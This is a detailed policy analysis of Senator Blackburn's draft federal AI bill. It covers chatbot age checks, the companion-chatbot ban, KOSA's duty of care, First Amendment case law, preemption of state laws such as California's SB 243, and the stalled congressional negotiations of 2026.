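On 25 February 2026, the FTC announced, on a vote of 2 to 0, that it would not enforce this rule against general-audience or mixed-audience services that collect personal information solely to determine a user's age. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads its consumer protection bureau, called age checks "some of the most child-protective technologies to emerge in decades". Companies have to meet six conditions, and several of them are stricter than Title V:

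| | Title V | FTC policy statement |
|---|---|---|
| Using age data for another purpose | No express ban | Not allowed |
| Keeping the data | As long as reasonably necessary to verify age or comply with the title | No longer than the age check requires, then prompt deletion |
| Sharing with an outside firm | Banned if read literally | Allowed if the firm can keep the data secure and gives written assurances |
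| Notice about the data collected | Not required | Clear notice to parents and children |
| Accuracy | Reliable and accurate | Reasonable steps to ensure that results are likely to be reasonably accurate |

The remaining condition, reasonable security, is much the same in both. A chatbot company could satisfy Title V and still lose the FTC's protection, for example by keeping children's photographs for its next round of age checks. The simplest fix would be for Blackburn to copy the FTC's conditions into section 503, since they are better drafted, particularly on outside firms.

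The FTC's promise covers only the age check. Once a company learns from a passport that a user is 11, COPPA requires it to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from her conversations. The promise is also only a policy statement, so the FTC can withdraw it. The agency also plans to review the COPPA rule.

### What the Supreme Court has allowed

When a law burdens speech, courts first decide how closely to examine it under the First Amendment. Under *strict scrutiny*, which most laws fail, the government has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech as little as possible. Under *intermediate scrutiny*, which many laws survive, the government has to show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

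In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided on 27 June 2025, the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to uphold a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that a state may keep material that is obscene for minors from them because they have no right to see it, and that this power includes requiring proof of age. He held that adults have a right to see the material but no right to avoid the age check, so the law burdens them only incidentally and intermediate scrutiny applies. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law burdens speech that adults have a right to see, and does so based on its content.

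The decision would help to defend age checks on a companion app that offers sexual role-play, but it would help much less with a general chatbot. Thomas's argument starts from speech that a state may deny to minors, and hardly anything an assistant says about algebra or tax forms is in that category. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of speech that the government may restrict for children alone. The Court also rejected California's argument that games were different because they were interactive, and a company that makes companion apps would certainly cite that part of *Brown*.

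Title V faces a further difficulty because it would check the age of someone using a homework assistant and then let her in whatever the result, whereas Texas checks a visitor's age to decide whether to let him in. Supporters could answer that the check is still useful, because a company that knows a user is 14 can take more care with her. But Congress could require checks only for companions, as the Judiciary Committee has proposed, and a judge could easily treat that narrower option as evidence that Title V burdens more speech than necessary.

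Compulsory accounts may also deter people from seeking information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because the justices thought people would be afraid to ask. Someone who wants to ask a chatbot about an abortion or a drinking problem may likewise be afraid to upload a driver's license first.

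The age checks for companions therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge, but the checks for every other chatbot have a poor chance. The ban's chances are harder to predict because they depend on whether a companion's output counts as speech.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The best-known ruling is from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case over a 14-year-old's suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. The company had compared its product to video games and other protected media, but Conway thought the comparison was not enough and that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind most chatbots. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive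 speech.

This was one district judge's view early in a case, and it does not bind other courts. Because the families settled, no appeals court will review it.

The Supreme Court came closest to the question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a social media case. The majority said that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges posts according to its own standards. It left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behavior. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company is still expressing anything if it leaves the decisions to an AI system.

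Conway's doubt is understandable, since nobody at Character Technologies chose the words its chatbot used, but it would be strange if the First Amendment did not apply to chatbots at all. If Congress banned them from criticizing the president, nearly everyone would see a violation. The users' right to receive information explains why, even if the software has no rights and its maker did not write the sentences. On that view, the companion ban restricts speech, and whether it is constitutional depends on how strong the government's reasons are.

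The government would say that section 504 regulates how a product behaves, not which ideas it expresses. The definition of a companion partly supports that argument, because it covers simulated friendship on any subject. Companies would reply that a chatbot simulates friendship only by saying friendly things, so an official has to read the conversation to know whether the law applies. If a court agreed with the companies and applied strict scrutiny, the thin evidence on harm from companions would become a serious weakness in the government's case. In *Brown*, the Court did not accept studies that found a correlation between violent games and aggression as sufficient evidence.

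Section 502's criminal offense on suicide raises a separate free speech problem because it covers encouragement. In 2014, the Minnesota Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a man who had urged strangers online to kill themselves. It upheld the state's ban on assisting suicide but struck down the bans on encouraging and advising it. The committee's narrower version of the offense would therefore be easier to defend.

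### State design laws in court

Several states have passed laws regulating the design of online services to make them safer for children. The rulings on these laws are the best guide to how KOSA would fare in court, but they are mixed.

In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit appeals court blocked the part of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code that required companies to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce that risk. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies judge content on the state's behalf. A district judge blocked the rest of the law in March 2025. The risk assessments that Blackburn dropped from her proposal might have faced a similar challenge, depending on how much they required companies to evaluate content.

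In September 2025, however, the same appeals court let most of a different California law stand for the time being. That law restricts personalized feeds for minors unless a parent consents. The court said that whether a feed is expressive depends on the facts about that feed. It blocked a rule requiring platforms to hide the number of "likes" from minors.

Two months later, the appeals court for Florida let that state enforce a law that keeps children under 14 off platforms with features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the law singles out platforms by their features rather than their content. But in December 2025, Judge Robert Pitman blocked a Texas law that would have required app stores to verify everyone's age. He compared it to making every bookstore check the age of every customer at the door. The same comparison could also apply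 to Title V's age checks for general chatbots.

The Supreme Court has so far avoided the issue. In August 2025, it let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age checks and parental consent for social media while a lawsuit continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

These rulings were all preliminary, and later decisions may change the results. But the laws that fared best in court restrict a feature regardless of the content it shows, while those that fared worst either make companies judge content or require an age check for nearly everything. KOSA's default settings resemble the first group, and its duty of care shares traits with both.

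### Would the duty of care lead platforms to remove lawful speech?

The critics' prediction that platforms would remove lawful posts to protect themselves has some precedent. In 2018, Congress made websites liable for facilitating prostitution, and Craigslist closed its personals section within days, including the parts for people looking for a date. After Britain's rules took effect in July 2025, BBC Verify found that X and Reddit had put age restrictions on posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and on a speech in Parliament about child abuse.

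Both laws differ somewhat from KOSA. The American law created liability for what users posted, and the British law names kinds of content that children must not see. Section 412 does neither, and three parts of its text address the critics' objections.

#### The focus on design

The duty applies only to design features, so a platform would not breach it merely by hosting a video. This is a good answer to people who fear that platforms would delete videos, but not to those who fear that platforms would stop recommending whole subjects.

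A company would have another option that critics tend to overlook. It could stop using minors' personal data to recommend posts and instead show them posts from the accounts they follow, in chronological order. That would reduce its risk under section 412 without requiring anyone to judge individual posts, and KOSA's default settings already push platforms in this direction. It would also cost the company money, since personalized feeds keep people watching. A platform that wanted to keep its personalized feed would be more likely to filter it.

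#### The exemption for searches

Section 412 does not require a platform to stop minors from "deliberately and independently" searching for something, so a gay teenager who looks for advice on coming out should be able to find it. But this exemption doesn't require the platform to keep the material or show it in search results, so a cautious company could still remove it.

The word "independently" could also cause trouble, because it is not obvious that a girl has searched independently if she types "how to lose" and the platform suggests the rest. Platforms might respond by switching off suggestions on sensitive subjects, which would be a small loss and possibly a sensible precaution.

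#### The bar on enforcement by viewpoint

No government body may enforce the duty of care based on the viewpoint users express. Suppose the FTC sued a platform because its feed recommended videos in favor of gender transition, but ignored another platform whose feed recommended videos against it. The first platform would have a strong defense under this rule.

The rule protects much less against a regulator who objects to a subject rather than an opinion. The FTC could say that a feed showed a 13-year-old too many videos about self-harm, whatever the videos said, and a recovered patient's story would count as one of them. It may also be hard to prove why a regulator chose one company over another. And the rule binds only governments, so it would not apply to a family that sued under state negligence law or Title VII.

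#### Effects on adults

The duty of care has no exception for platforms that don't know their users' ages. KOSA doesn't require age checks, but a platform would have to either make its feed more cautious for everyone or find out which users are minors. Some companies would surely choose to check ages, and social media users would then face the same privacy problems that Title V creates.

On its own, KOSA's duty of care would probably lead platforms to recommend less material about sensitive subjects to minors and some adults, but it gives them little reason to delete lawful posts. Title III's repeal of Section 230 would give them a reason, because people could then sue over the posts themselves. KOSA's focus on design features would no longer protect a platform that merely hosted the posts, and neither the search exemption nor the viewpoint rule applies to such suits. The critics' prediction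 is so much more convincing for Blackburn's draft than for the standalone bill.

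## Should federal child safety law override state law?

On child safety, Blackburn's draft mostly sets minimum standards that states can exceed, so a company that obeyed every federal rule in it could still face stricter ones in California or New York. Blackburn nonetheless presents the draft as "one rulebook" for artificial intelligence, and its formal title refers to eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos".

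### What each clause would do

| Clause | Where it applies | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| Section 441 | Title IV (KOSA) | Federal law overrides a state law only where the two conflict, and states may give minors greater protection. |
| Section 505(e) | Title V (GUARD Act) | States may go on enforcing any law that protects chatbot users at least as well as Title V. |
| Section 734 | Title VII (AI LEAD Act) | Federal law overrides a state law only where the two conflict. |
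| Section 1701 | The whole draft | Nothing in the draft overrides a "generally applicable" law. |

Title I has no clause of its own on overriding state law, so courts would apply their ordinary test. Under that test, federal law overrides a state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. A stricter state duty on chatbot developers would probably survive, since Title I requires the FTC to set only "minimum" safeguards.

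Under section 441, a state could ban autoplay for everyone under 17, because platforms could switch it off without breaking any rule in Title IV. But a state law that required platforms to hide parental tools from minors would conflict with Title IV, which requires platforms to tell minors when those tools are on. The state could argue that secret monitoring gives minors "greater protection", which section 441 allows. The draft doesn't define protection, so a judge would have to decide whether it includes a minor's privacy from their parents. The federal rule would probably win, because a platform could not comply with both laws.

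Under section 505(e) of the U.S. Senate text, a state law qualifies if it is "at least as protective" as Title V and the regulations under it. It is unclear whether a court should compare whole laws or individual rules. A state law that qualifies at first could also stop qualifying later, because the U.S. Attorney General can write regulations that raise the standard.

A state law that fell short would not automatically be overridden, though, because section 505(e) only protects state laws and no other clause in Title V overrides the ones it leaves out. To avoid following such a law, a company would still have to show that it conflicts with Title V. If a state required a notice every three hours and Title V required one every 30 minutes, the company could satisfy both by following the federal rule.

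Section 734 would rarely matter to families, because they could bring state and federal claims together. A state's two-year deadline for suing, for example, would still apply to the state claim, while the Title VII claim would have a four-year deadline. The section would matter if a state tried to shield its AI companies. For example, a state law that protected developers from all lawsuits once they passed a state audit could not block a Title VII claim.

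The draft's biggest effect on state law might come from Title III, which would repeal Section 230. Section 230 preempts state laws that impose liability inconsistent with it, and platforms regularly use it against state claims over harm to children. Repealing it would remove a federal limit that has been in place since 1996 and give states more power than any of the four clauses does.

### What "generally applicable" leaves unclear

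Section 1701 protects "any generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", but the draft doesn't define "generally applicable". LawAI, which analyzes AI legislation, uses the term to describe what the moratorium Congress considered in 2025 would have overridden: every state AI law that was not generally applicable. In that sense, Kentucky's consumer protection act is generally applicable because it covers other products as well as chatbots, while a law written only for companion chatbots is not.

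The rest of the section is confusing because it extends to a law "that may address artificial intelligence". California's attorney general could argue that a statute about AI therefore qualifies. A company would reply that the statute must still be generally applicable, and that a statute regulating only chatbots is not. The company has the better argument, because otherwise the words "generally applicable" would have no purpose.

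Some laws are harder to classify. Section 1701 also protects "a scheme of sectoral governance", presumably meaning regulation of a particular field, such as medicine or banking. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional. That law is part of how the state regulates therapists, but its main rules are about AI, so a lawyer could reasonably argue for either classification.

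Section 1701 doesn't override any state law, so a state that lost this argument would lose only one layer of protection for a law written for AI. The clause on state law in the relevant title would then apply, and in the children's titles those clauses are generous to states.

A generally applicable state law would have stronger protection from preemption. Section 1701 applies "notwithstanding any other provision", so it overrides section 734, and a state's ordinary negligence law would still apply even where it conflicted with Title VII. Companies might cite *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which the Supreme Court held that a clause preserving common-law claims did not save a claim that conflicted with a federal car safety standard. But unlike section 1701, that clause did not expressly rule out preemption.

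The same wording makes it unclear whether KOSA can still bar state attorneys general from basing state-law suits on its duty of care. A state could argue that this restriction interferes with its generally applicable ban on unfair practices, so section 1701 cancels the restriction. Blackburn probably didn't intend that, since the restriction was one of the concessions that got KOSA through the Senate in 2024. She could clarify this by adding one sentence to the bill.

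### How three state laws would fare

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that respond like a human and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. New York's law on AI companions has applied since November 2025 and protects users of all ages. Utah's law, in force since May 2025, covers chatbots that offer something like therapy.

| State rule | Nearest rule in the draft | Would the state rule survive? |
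|---|---|---|
| California: remind known minors at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break | Title V: notice every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human | Yes. A company could add the break reminder to a federal notice. |
| California: have a public protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services | None | Yes |
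| California: take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing known minors sexual images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct | Title V: a crime to offer a chatbot that poses a risk of soliciting minors | Yes |
| California: injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Title V: no private suits. Title VII: damages for proven harm | Yes |
| New York: detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | None | Yes |
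| New York: notice at the start and every three hours that the user is not talking to a human | Title V: notice at the start and every 30 minutes | Yes, but the federal rule would make it redundant. |
| Utah: makers of mental health chatbots may not sell what users type | Title V: a ban on selling age-check data only | Yes |

A company trying to escape SB 243 would probably ask the court to compare the two laws as a whole. California neither requires age checks nor bans minors from using companions, so the company could argue that SB 243 is less protective than Title V and that section 505(e) doesn't cover it. Even if the court agreed, the company would still have to show a conflict, and there doesn't seem to be one. California lets companies offer companions to minors but doesn't require them to, so a company could exclude minors, as Title V requires, and still follow every rule in SB 243.

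California's rules for minors would then apply to fewer products, because federal law would bar minors from using companions. They would still matter for general assistants, because SB 243 defines a companion by what the chatbot can do, while Title V defines it by what its maker designed it to do. An assistant that a 16-year-old talks to about her breakup every night may be a companion under California law but not under federal law. In that case, California's reminders and crisis protocol would still protect her.

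The draft has no specific rule against selling chat histories. Utah's ban on such sales would remain in force, but it covers only mental health chatbots, and a role-play app might well fall outside it.

The draft would override state laws that are more lenient than Title V on the same point. For example, if a state let parents approve an AI companion for a 16-year-old, the company would still have to comply with section 504.

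### The case for a ceiling

Supporters of a ceiling argue that a chatbot company runs one service for the whole country and often knows only roughly where a user is. If California sets a stricter rule, the company may apply it everywhere because that is simpler than running two versions. Parents in Tennessee would then live under a law they had no vote on.

Differing state laws also cost companies money, even when they can obey all of them. Companies have to work out whether each state's definition covers their product, keep separate records and answer to several regulators. California's SB 243, for example, requires companies to send the state annual reports on their crisis referrals starting in July 2027. One report is a modest burden, but twenty with different questions would not be, especially for a small developer. Large companies, which child safety advocates distrust most, can spread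 the expense over many more users, so a patchwork of state laws could give them an advantage over smaller competitors.

The draft's floor would do little to reduce these costs, because it would add federal rules to the state laws and override almost none of them. People who want a single set of rules for companies have good reason to be disappointed with the children's titles.

The argument is weaker where companies can follow the strictest rule. Break reminders don't need uniform national timing, and a crisis protocol that satisfies California's law would probably come close to satisfying New York's.

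The case for overriding state law is stronger for age checks. Section 505(e) would let a state require identity documents from everyone, even if federal regulators had approved a face scan that stored nothing. A company might then have to collect documents in some states and not others, and each new store of documents would be another target for hackers. Congress could set uniform approved methods for checking age and leave states free to do more on everything else.

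### The case for a floor

States have acted faster than Congress. California's legislature introduced and passed SB 243 in 2025, while KOSA has been before Congress since February 2022. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president warned them not to.

On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove preemption from a House AI proposal. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that they included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. The legislators warned that a freeze would hamper them while AI was advancing quickly. They have an obvious interest in keeping their powers, but the nearly even party split suggests that they are not just objecting to Trump.

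A ceiling would also prevent states from making up for Congress's mistakes. If Title V's definition of a companion turned out to miss the most harmful products, a state could not extend its own law to cover them in its next session. Children in every state would have to wait for Congress to amend the federal law.

Another reason to let states differ is that nobody yet knows whether banning AI companions protects teenagers better than audits or parental controls do. If one state banned companions and a neighboring state required crisis protocols, researchers could compare what happened to similar teenagers. A single national rule would make that comparison impossible.

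A floor therefore seems the better choice for most child safety rules, with age-check methods as the main exception. The best argument against a floor is the expense for small companies, but Congress could reduce that expense without blocking state laws by exempting those companies from some reporting duties.

### What the White House has said about state child safety laws

Blackburn's influence over this issue goes back to the 2025 moratorium. In late June 2025, she negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz that would have shortened it to five years and spared state laws on child online safety, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. She abandoned the compromise within days because companies could have used that condition against the laws the compromise was meant to protect. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. She argued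 that Congress should not block the states until it had passed protections such as KOSA.

Trump seemed to accept part of her position in his executive order of December 2025. He told his advisers to recommend a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws, but not to propose overriding lawful state laws on "child safety protections". He also called for a framework that protected children, prevented censorship, respected copyright and safeguarded communities. These aims closely match the "4 Cs" in the summary that Blackburn published eight days later.

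The exception for child safety covers only the recommendation to Congress. Other parts of the order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Neither part exempts laws on child safety. Suing over a child suicide protocol would hurt the administration politically, but the order does not prevent it. The order cannot override a state law by itself, which only Congress or a court can do.

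The White House sent Congress its framework on 20 March 2026, two days after Blackburn released her draft. On children, it recommended parental controls, features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm, and age checks for AI services that minors are likely to use. These recommendations overlap with Titles IV and V. But the framework gave a parent's statement of a child's age as an example of an acceptable check, and that would probably not count as proof under Title V. It also warned Congress against vague standards and open-ended liability. Critics would readily make the same objections to both of Blackburn's duties of care and to Title VII.

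The framework's exception for state child safety laws was narrower than the executive order's. The order had exempted child safety laws in general, while the framework said Congress should let states enforce their *generally applicable* laws protecting children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, even when AI produced the material. SB 243 easily fits the order's wording but probably doesn't fit the framework's, because it applies only to chatbots. A federal law based on the framework might override SB 243 as an undue burden on AI.

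Section 1701 of Blackburn's draft uses the same phrase with very different results, because other clauses protect laws written for AI. If Congress kept section 1701 but replaced those clauses with a broad override, state companion laws would be among the first preempted.

### The House freeze on state laws

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their own discussion draft on 4 June. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on how people use or deploy models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office cited California's law on publishing summaries of training data as one the draft would override.

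Blackburn apparently had no part in this draft, which deals mainly with the safety of advanced models and with jobs. It would have left most of SB 243 in force, because that law regulates the companies that operate companion chatbots. But the line between development and deployment is not always clear. A state law requiring developers to train a model to recognize suicidal teenagers would probably count as regulating development. States might therefore have been unable to add some of the safeguards that Congress had left out.

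Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the bill would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that states had already done far more on child safety than the draft would. Both criticisms are fair when the draft is compared with what states might do later, but it would not have repealed most of the child safety laws they had already passed.

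Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that it would still override state safeguards. Nat Purser of the AI auditing group AVERI welcomed the bill's "narrower preemption" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

### Blackburn's June negotiations

Blackburn's main attempt at a bargain became public on 8 June. Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that she was leading talks with the White House on a package that would combine preemption of state AI laws with rules to protect children and combat deepfakes. Her spokesperson said the package would include the Senate version of KOSA, age verification requirements and the NO FAKES Act. The NO FAKES Act, which covers digital copies of people's voices and faces, is also Title XII of her draft.

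The parts the spokesperson named did not include the ban on AI companions, Title I's duty of care, the right to sue under Title VII or the repeal of Section 230. If that list was complete, Blackburn was willing to give up most of what her draft would have done about chatbots to pass KOSA. KOSA would not cover most standalone chatbots, so children who used them would have gained little from the trade.

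The age checks were changing too. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* that the package would include the App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores check users' ages. That would relieve chatbot companies of much of the work Title V would give them. But a teenager could still open a chatbot in a web browser without going through an app store.

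It is less clear what the states would have lost. Stan said state AI laws would be blocked for three years, but that figure may have come from the House draft released six days earlier, which had a freeze of the same length. Blackburn's office promised no "blanket preemption of all laws regulating AI or child safety", according to IAPP's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption*. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that the office called its approach "subject-matter" preemption.

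Those descriptions could fit a large change from section 441. If "subject-matter" preemption meant that states could not regulate any subject the federal package covered, they could not have set stricter rules than KOSA's for the design of social media. Congress could override some state child safety laws this way and still keep the promise to avoid "blanket" preemption. Without a published text, it is impossible to say how far Blackburn was willing to restrict states' freedom to exceed the federal minimum in her draft.

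#### Why the deal stalled

Mitchell wrote on 17 June that Blackburn was about to introduce the package. A week later, Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that the talks were difficult. Child safety groups were uncomfortable with overriding state laws, and White House officials disagreed about how many to override. The House and Senate were still far apart over KOSA's duty of care.

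The child safety groups had the most to lose, because they would have had to accept limits on laws that already protected children in return for a duty of care that the House might later remove. Some conservatives who wanted relief from state AI laws also disliked the trade. The James Madison Institute called preemption on these terms "a Pyrrhic victory" because it thought KOSA and the age checks would restrict speech, and it urged the administration to reject the trade.

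Blackburn does not appear to have introduced the package. In August, the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA, her best-known provision, without attaching it to a wider deal on state AI laws. KOSA could still become law, but the debate over it was now separate from the debate over state AI laws, and Blackburn no longer had an obvious way to use one as leverage in the other.

### The September Senate draft

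By September, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were working on a bill that would put a duty of care on AI developers and override state AI laws. Stan, citing Reuters, named those three, and not Blackburn, as running the main Senate negotiations over AI.

This duty of care has little in common with Blackburn's. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, such as the biological and nuclear threats Cruz mentioned. It would apply only to the most capable models. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though that decision could be challenged in federal court. A companion app that encouraged a teenager to harm herself, though dangerous, would not be a catastrophic risk in this sense.

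The reported terms included none of Blackburn's child safety provisions. If the override covered every state law written for AI, it would remove SB 243 without putting a federal rule for children in its place, an outcome Blackburn had called "AI amnesty". State laws on companion chatbots, including SB 243, would stay in force if the override covered only state laws on catastrophic risk. The negotiators had not published a text showing which state laws it would cover.

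Those talks soon reached a standstill as well, Everett and Gold (2026) reported on 29 September in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said the parties did not yet agree and that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

The next day, Cruz blocked Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) described it as the return of a long-running rift between them over how to regulate AI. The bill was not one of her child safety provisions, but Cruz chairs the committee that handles KOSA and most AI legislation, so a broad deal that included those provisions would have needed his help.

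### Where things stand in December 2026

The lame-duck session has begun, and there is no sign that Congress has passed a law overriding state AI laws or that Cruz's committee has voted on the September draft. Associated Press' *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee* (2026) noted that Blackburn must leave the Senate to become governor. Negotiations will therefore probably resume without her next year.

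Blackburn's departure makes a trade of preemption for child safety rules less predictable. She was unusual in wanting both a national AI law and strong rules for children, and she had shown in 2025 that she could stop a preemption bill that lacked them. A future negotiator could keep the preemption and drop the rules for children, although that would risk the kind of opposition that led to the 99 to 1 vote in 2025.

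As governor, Blackburn could also sign state laws on chatbots and minors after her move to Nashville, but a federal ceiling would limit what those laws could do. For now, companies that offer AI companions to minors still have to follow the rules in California, New York and Utah.
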